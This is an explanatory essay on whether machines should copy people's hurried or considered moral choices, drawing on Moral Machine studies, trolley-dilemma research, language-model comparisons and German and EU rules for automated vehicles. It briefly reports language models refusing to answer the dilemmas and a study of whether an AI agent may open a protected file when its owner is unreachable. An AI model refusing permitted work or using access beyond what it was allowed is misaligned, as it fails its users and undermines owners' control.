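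Two models of the same person, built from different sessions, agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people. This comparison makes individuals look more alike than they are, because the models of different people used up to ten times as much data and so contained less random error. A better benchmark is the simulated person, who always follows the same rule. Models of that person still disagreed 10.7% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine the rule precisely. Models of real people disagreed 17.3% of the time, so more than half of people's apparent instability may come from the small amount of data.

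Inconsistency matters less for a model of a whole population. If 70 people in 100 prefer patient A, and everyone goes against their own preference 14% of the time, about 64 will choose A, which is still a majority. But inconsistency could be a serious problem for a machine meant to represent one person, because that person might reject a day later what the machine learned from them.

Some changes in people's answers may not be noise. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about the same sort of kidney decisions and asked them to explain their reasoning. Four changed their opinions during the interview, apparently because they learned something about their own views by talking about the cases. Six were unsure of some decisions, and some of these six said more information about the patients might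 change their minds. When someone's view has changed, a model that averages their earlier and later answers represents neither view.

Ten of the 20 participants also used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple sum. Suppose someone cares whether a patient has children but not how many. A linear model gives each child the same weight, so it will overvalue a patient with four children or undervalue a patient with one. Other participants ignored most of the features to make a hard comparison manageable. A more flexible model could represent such rules, but it would need more answers from each person to learn them.

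Interviews have limits too, because people asked to justify a choice may invent a rule for it. The 20 interviews can show that people reason in different ways, but not how common each way is. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with a lot of human oversight.

### What response times and deadlines would add

A single choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, which the time they take to answer could help to show. Kim and colleagues compared their model's predictions with 22,451 answers from the United States and found that people answered faster when the model's predictions were more certain. They suggest using this relationship to learn people's weights from fewer answers. If someone immediately spares a doctor rather than an athlete, they probably give the doctor much more weight, and if they hesitate,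 probably only slightly more.

Response times could also show which questions to repeat, because people are more likely to change a slow answer. But people also answer slowly when they read slowly or get distracted. Kim and colleagues dropped every answer that took more than two minutes, which removes long interruptions but not short ones. A model would need to compare each response time with the person's usual speed and with other people's times on the same dilemma.

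To test whether time pressure changes people's values or only adds noise to their choices, researchers could give the same people the same pairs of victims several times, with and without a deadline. They could then fit the value-of-life model to the answers, multiplying the difference between two victims' values by a number k. If time pressure only adds noise, as the driving experiments suggest, a lower k with the same values would fit all the hurried choices. The repeated pairs without a deadline are essential because they show how often people change their answers anyway, which a researcher could otherwise mistake for an effect of time pressure.

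### Language models on trolley dilemmas

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text instead of from tables of choices. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models come closer to human preferences on the Moral Machine. The improvement follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the gap by about the same proportion. This held after the researchers allowed for differences between model families and in reasoning capabilities.

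A close match with human answers doesn't necessarily show good moral judgement. Those answers include the preference for high-status people that visitors rejected when they could set the sliders themselves. Larger models may also have memorized more of what people have written about the Moral Machine, including its published results. A model with the same priorities as people, but which applied them without random variation, would still answer differently, because it might spare the young every time instead of three times out of four.

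Some differences between people and language models depend on how researchers ask the question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models had a stronger bias towards inaction than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Newer models have since replaced those in the study and may not share these biases.

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) compares the choices of models from several companies to more than 100 million human votes on 27 trolley cases. It also examines whether the models' explanations fit their choices, and whether details such as a bribe or a family relationship affect those choices. With so many votes, the human percentages are very precise, but many of the cases are deliberately absurd, and people may have voted for whatever amused them.

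*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes an attempt to give models particular moral preferences through extra training, and compares their choices with the Moral Machine results. In early tests, the models often refused to answer the dilemmas because of their built-in safety measures. Human visitors to the Moral Machine website couldn't refuse without leaving, so comparing only the models' answers with theirs leaves out the models' refusals. Researchers could give both people and models a third option, like the one Bigman and Gray offered, and see whether they also agree about when not to choose between victims.

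## Should a machine copy the hurried choice, the considered one, or neither?

The case for copying hurried choices is weak, because machines don't share the limits that make people hurry. Researchers disagree more about considered choices. Some would build them into machines, some would correct them first, and others would ignore them. Most of this debate is about self-driving cars.

If time pressure only adds noise to people's choices, it hardly matters whether a machine copies the hurried or the considered ones. A car that always spares whichever victim most people would spare will act the same either way. Its behavior will differ only if haste changes people's priorities.

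In a hypothetical case, people with one second to decide spare a pedestrian rather than the car's only passenger 60% of the time, but divide evenly after reflection. In the Danish laboratory experiment by Frank and colleagues, a five-second limit had a similar effect on observers. A preference can also appear only when people have more time. Sütfeld and colleagues found a tendency to hit men rather than women only among drivers with four seconds to decide. Drivers with one second spared the man in four of seven trials, which are too few to show much.

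### Matching decisions made in the same context

Sütfeld and colleagues argue that moral intuitions depend heavily on context and that none holds in every context. They conclude that a model for one kind of situation should be based on human decisions made in that kind of situation, which is why they used a virtual car.

A driver's situation includes having almost no time, so the argument, taken literally, favours data from people given a second or less. But Sütfeld and colleagues also infer from their hurried drivers' inconsistency that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly", and that algorithms can be preferable under high time pressure. If hurried choices are too unreliable to leave to drivers, it is strange to use those choices as the standard for the machine that replaces the drivers.

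One option is for the machine to learn from people who see what a driver would see, including the road and the possible victims, but have enough time to take it in. This fits the researchers' remark that a car can act within milliseconds on the basis of long research and debate. But somebody then has to decide which parts of the context are morally relevant and which only interfere with judgment, and data on choices can't settle that.

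People usually excuse a driver who makes a bad choice in a fraction of a second, without necessarily approving of the choice. A programmer who copied that choice would not have the same excuse. In the pedestrian case, the literal version of the proposal would build in the 60% preference, but the version that removes the driver's limits would not.

### Using considered judgements

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, point out that people make the morally important decisions long before a crash, when they plan how the car will respond. The car only carries out those decisions. Planners have time to reflect, so it seems they should rely on judgements that survive reflection. They may even need different principles. Nyholm and Smids suggest that minimising expected deaths may be a better aim for planning than for judging how a driver reacted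 in an emergency.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues make a similar argument for their website in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*. According to a critical article in Mind Matters (2020), they hold that armchair decisions are better than those made in the heat of the moment. The article replies that a quarterback on the field deserves more trust than someone watching the game. But a quarterback has practised thousands of passes and seen the results, while drivers have no practice at choosing victims.

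A more serious problem is that extra time doesn't guarantee better thinking. Visitors to the Moral Machine had no deadline, but nothing made them reflect. Time also lets people work out which answer looks good, and Sütfeld and colleagues suggest this is why only their unhurried drivers tended to spare women.

Someone who relies on considered judgements would drop the preference for pedestrians, since it disappears when people reflect. But it matters why people gave it up. They may have noticed a passenger they had overlooked, which would correct a mistake, or imagined themselves in the passenger seat, which would be self-interest. Either way, the considered answers are evenly split, so the programmer can't use them to decide what to do.

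### Why programming a car differs from a trolley case

Even a considered judgment about a trolley case may not settle how to program a car. Nyholm and Smids describe a car with five passengers that meets a heavy truck in its lane. The car can avoid a collision only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. In a trolley case, we would know that either five people or one will die, but the car can only estimate the truck's weight and speed, the grip of the road, and the chances that the truck driver will brake or the man will jump aside.

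Many people who would refuse to swerve if it were certain to kill the man might accept a 1% chance of killing him. Dilemmas with certain deaths can't show at what level of risk they would change their minds. Sütfeld and colleagues note that their type of model can include probabilities of injury. The simplest way is to multiply each victim's value by the chance of death, but this makes a moral assumption that people may not share, that a 1% risk of death is exactly a hundredth as bad as a certain death.

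Responsibility also differs between trolley cases and decisions about self-driving cars. In a trolley case one person decides, and philosophers usually set aside who is to blame. With cars, manufacturers, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and ordinary citizens have to negotiate a solution, and somebody has to answer for the crashes. *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (Nyholm, 2023) describes how Uber offered a financial settlement to the family of Elaine Herzberg after one of its test cars killed her in Arizona in 2018.

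He also reports that the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm argue that people who create a danger may have to bear more of the risk. In the pedestrian case, whether the pedestrian ran into the road without looking could matter more than whether survey participants had one second or ten minutes to decide.

Defenders of trolley cases reply that thought experiments needn't be realistic. The philosopher Geoff Keeling compares them to the ideal gas law, which is useful although no real gas obeys it exactly. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that sceptics must identify a difference that prevents us from applying conclusions about trolley cases to cars. Uncertainty seems to be such a difference when the question is how much risk a car may impose on a bystander. It matters less for simpler questions, such as whether five deaths are worse than one.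 Nyholm now takes a milder view than in 2016. He thinks the comparison with trolley cases is useful, if only to show what is special about cars, but should be one method among several.

### Treating public preferences as one input

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose a compromise between following public opinion and ignoring it. Their procedure has two stages:

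1. Researchers screen the preferences. They check that the sample is representative, that people understood the question and had time to reflect, and that the answers don't depend on wording or order.
2. Policymakers and experts, informed where possible by citizens' juries, compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories. The more theories support a preference, the stronger its claim to shape policy.

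They apply this to the Moral Machine results using utilitarian, contractualist and Kantian ethics. None of the three supports saving women over men, so they reject that preference however popular it is. Utilitarians, contractualists and the public all support saving the greater number. In an earlier study they cite, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than toss a coin between five and one. They leave open whether age should matter, suggesting that large differences might count but small ones should not.

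One difficulty with the procedure is that public preferences often have little effect on its result. It discards preferences that most theories reject, and policymakers could have justified the ones that most theories support without a survey. The public's views make a difference mainly when the theories conflict. Savulescu and colleagues want them to count for more in those cases, but admit to having no ready method for resolving the conflicts.

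Screening is also difficult. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine answers fairly robust, partly because written and pictorial versions gave the same results. But when Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, most did so for every feature except the number of victims. Savulescu and colleagues also suggest using small studies of behaviour to correct survey answers. They cite the experiments with mice and virtual reality, but the experiments with orphans' meals suggest the opposite correction, so it isn't clear which way to adjust the answers.

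In the pedestrian case, the two kinds of correction could conflict. Giving people time to reflect removes their preference for saving pedestrians, but correcting their answers to match behaviour in emergencies might restore it, because people in emergencies act in haste. The second stage would then have to resolve the conflict. A contractualist who didn't know whether they would be the pedestrian or the passenger would want an equal chance of survival, so the preference would need further support, such as the argument that passengers, unlike pedestrians, chose to use a dangerous machine.

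### Rejecting the data altogether

Jaques (2019), in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, argues that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy", so a choice that seems acceptable once can be terrible as a general rule. If every car swerved to save children at the expense of the elderly, she writes, old people could not safely cross a supermarket car park. A rule against sparing jaywalkers would amount to a death penalty for jaywalking. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, it would make sense for everyone to walk in the road.

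Jaques also thinks the website's format encourages prejudice. Visitors who see only that one person is a doctor and another is homeless have almost nothing else to base a choice on. Looking at policies instead adds other options, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines. For the crashes these measures don't prevent, she suggests that chance might be fairer than a rule that favors some people over others.

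The car park example is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car couldn't stop, which should be rare at parking speeds. But a rule can be unfair to old people even if it rarely kills them. A harder problem for Jaques is that cars still need some response when they can't stop in time. "Brake and stay in lane" is also a policy, and it puts some people at more risk than others. Rejecting the survey data doesn't show which policy is best.

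Others object to letting the public decide at all. The philosopher John Harris, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, calls it "outrageous in the extreme" to settle who lives by sampling individual preferences. He thinks such decisions need slow legal and moral deliberation. *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking* (Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin, 2019) also rejects the experiment as a guide to policy. *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* (Rigley, 2022) summarizes a critique by Hubert Etienne, describing the moral compasses recorded by the website as fickle, contradictory and error-prone.

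The Moral Machine's creators answer that they never claimed popular views are right. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, they describe the role of such data as modest and say it needs responsible oversight. They argue mainly on practical grounds that ethicists' work will have been useless if people dislike how self-driving cars handle dilemmas and so refuse to use them, even though the cars would save many lives.

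There is good reason to find out what the public will accept, but forced choices may not measure it well. In an earlier survey by members of the team, 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. Yet they rated their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families at 50 out of 100, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. In 2016 a Mercedes representative said its cars would put their occupants first. Judging by those ratings, customers should have been pleased, but there was a public outcry and he withdrew the statement. People evidently answer differently as buyers, as citizens and as players of an online game.

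In the pedestrian case, Jaques would ask what happens to pedestrians and passengers if every car follows the rule. She could not answer that from either the 60% or the even split.

### Official rules on unavoidable accidents

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the rules prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't. Savulescu and colleagues interpret this last rule as a ban on changing course to hit an uninvolved person.

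The commission also distinguished drivers from programmers. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. Courts make these judgments afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn them into general rules in advance. Courts can therefore excuse a driver's hurried choice without making it a model for machines to copy.

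Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles contains a similar ban. A car that used the Moral Machine's weights for age, sex or social status would break these rules.

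Being inside or outside a car isn't a personal characteristic of this kind, so the ban doesn't settle the pedestrian case. The commission's rule about uninvolved people is more relevant, because it would protect someone on the pavement from a car that swerves to save its passenger, regardless of what people prefer in a survey or how long they had to think.

### Studying ordinary traffic instead

Dario Cecchini, Sean Brantley and Veljko Dubljević argued in 2023 that researchers should study everyday traffic decisions instead of trolley-like crashes. They proposed showing people low-stakes situations in virtual reality, varying the driver's character, the action and its consequences. Trolley cases normally leave out the driver's character, although people may judge the same manoeuvre differently if the driver is reckless rather than careful.

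Everyday decisions also distribute risk. Sütfeld and colleagues give the example of deciding when to take a minor risk in overtaking a cyclist. If passing slightly closer adds a one-in-100-million chance of killing the cyclist, and a fleet of cars does this a billion times, about ten cyclists will die even though none of the cars faced a dilemma.

This approach suits uncertain outcomes better than trolley cases do, but what people approve of in traffic may still be wrong. Many drivers think mild speeding is fine, and a car that copied them would be more dangerous than necessary. In the pedestrian case, everyday data could show whether hurried people are applying a habit of giving way to pedestrians, but not whether that habit should extend to crashes in which giving way kills a passenger.

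### Quick rules as stored agreements

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account of when to trust a quick answer. Contractualists hold that people with conflicting interests should follow the rules they would agree on under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of time and effort, so people use shortcuts. They may follow a rule based on earlier agreements, imagine what would happen if everyone acted in a certain way, or simulate a negotiation between those affected. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among such methods according to the stakes and the time and effort each method requires.

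In their formal version, the best agreement is the one with the highest product of everyone's gains, compared with what they would have without an agreement. The system picks the method with the highest expected value of

(gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × …) − cost of the method

Here is a made-up example with two people:

| Method | Gains | Product | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
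| Follow a stored rule | 7 and 2 | 14 | 0.5 | 13.5 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 4 and 4 | 16 | 3 | 13 |

Negotiation leads to a better agreement, but the improvement is too small to justify negotiating. If all the gains were ten times larger, the products would be 1,400 and 1,600, and negotiation would be justified.

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on language models with 240 cases, such as whether an AI agent may open a protected file when its owner is unreachable. In half of the cases, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose a method fell between the two on both accuracy and length. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and used simulated negotiation as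 the standard for the hard cases, which partly explains why that method scored so high.

An unavoidable crash doesn't fit this scheme easily, because the person who dies gains nothing from the agreement. People would have to agree on a rule before they know who will be in danger. Most people are sometimes passengers and sometimes pedestrians, so a rule that reduces deaths overall could benefit them all. People who never travel by car would probably bargain for more protection for pedestrians. To simulate this bargaining, designers need to know what people want, so the problems with survey data apply here too.

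On this account, the hurried preference for pedestrians might be a stored agreement that drivers must not run into people. That rule works well in ordinary traffic, where braking rarely kills anyone in the car. Designers would have to work out whether people would still accept the rule when a car can obey it only by killing its passenger. They could spend months on that question, and the car could then apply their answer in milliseconds.
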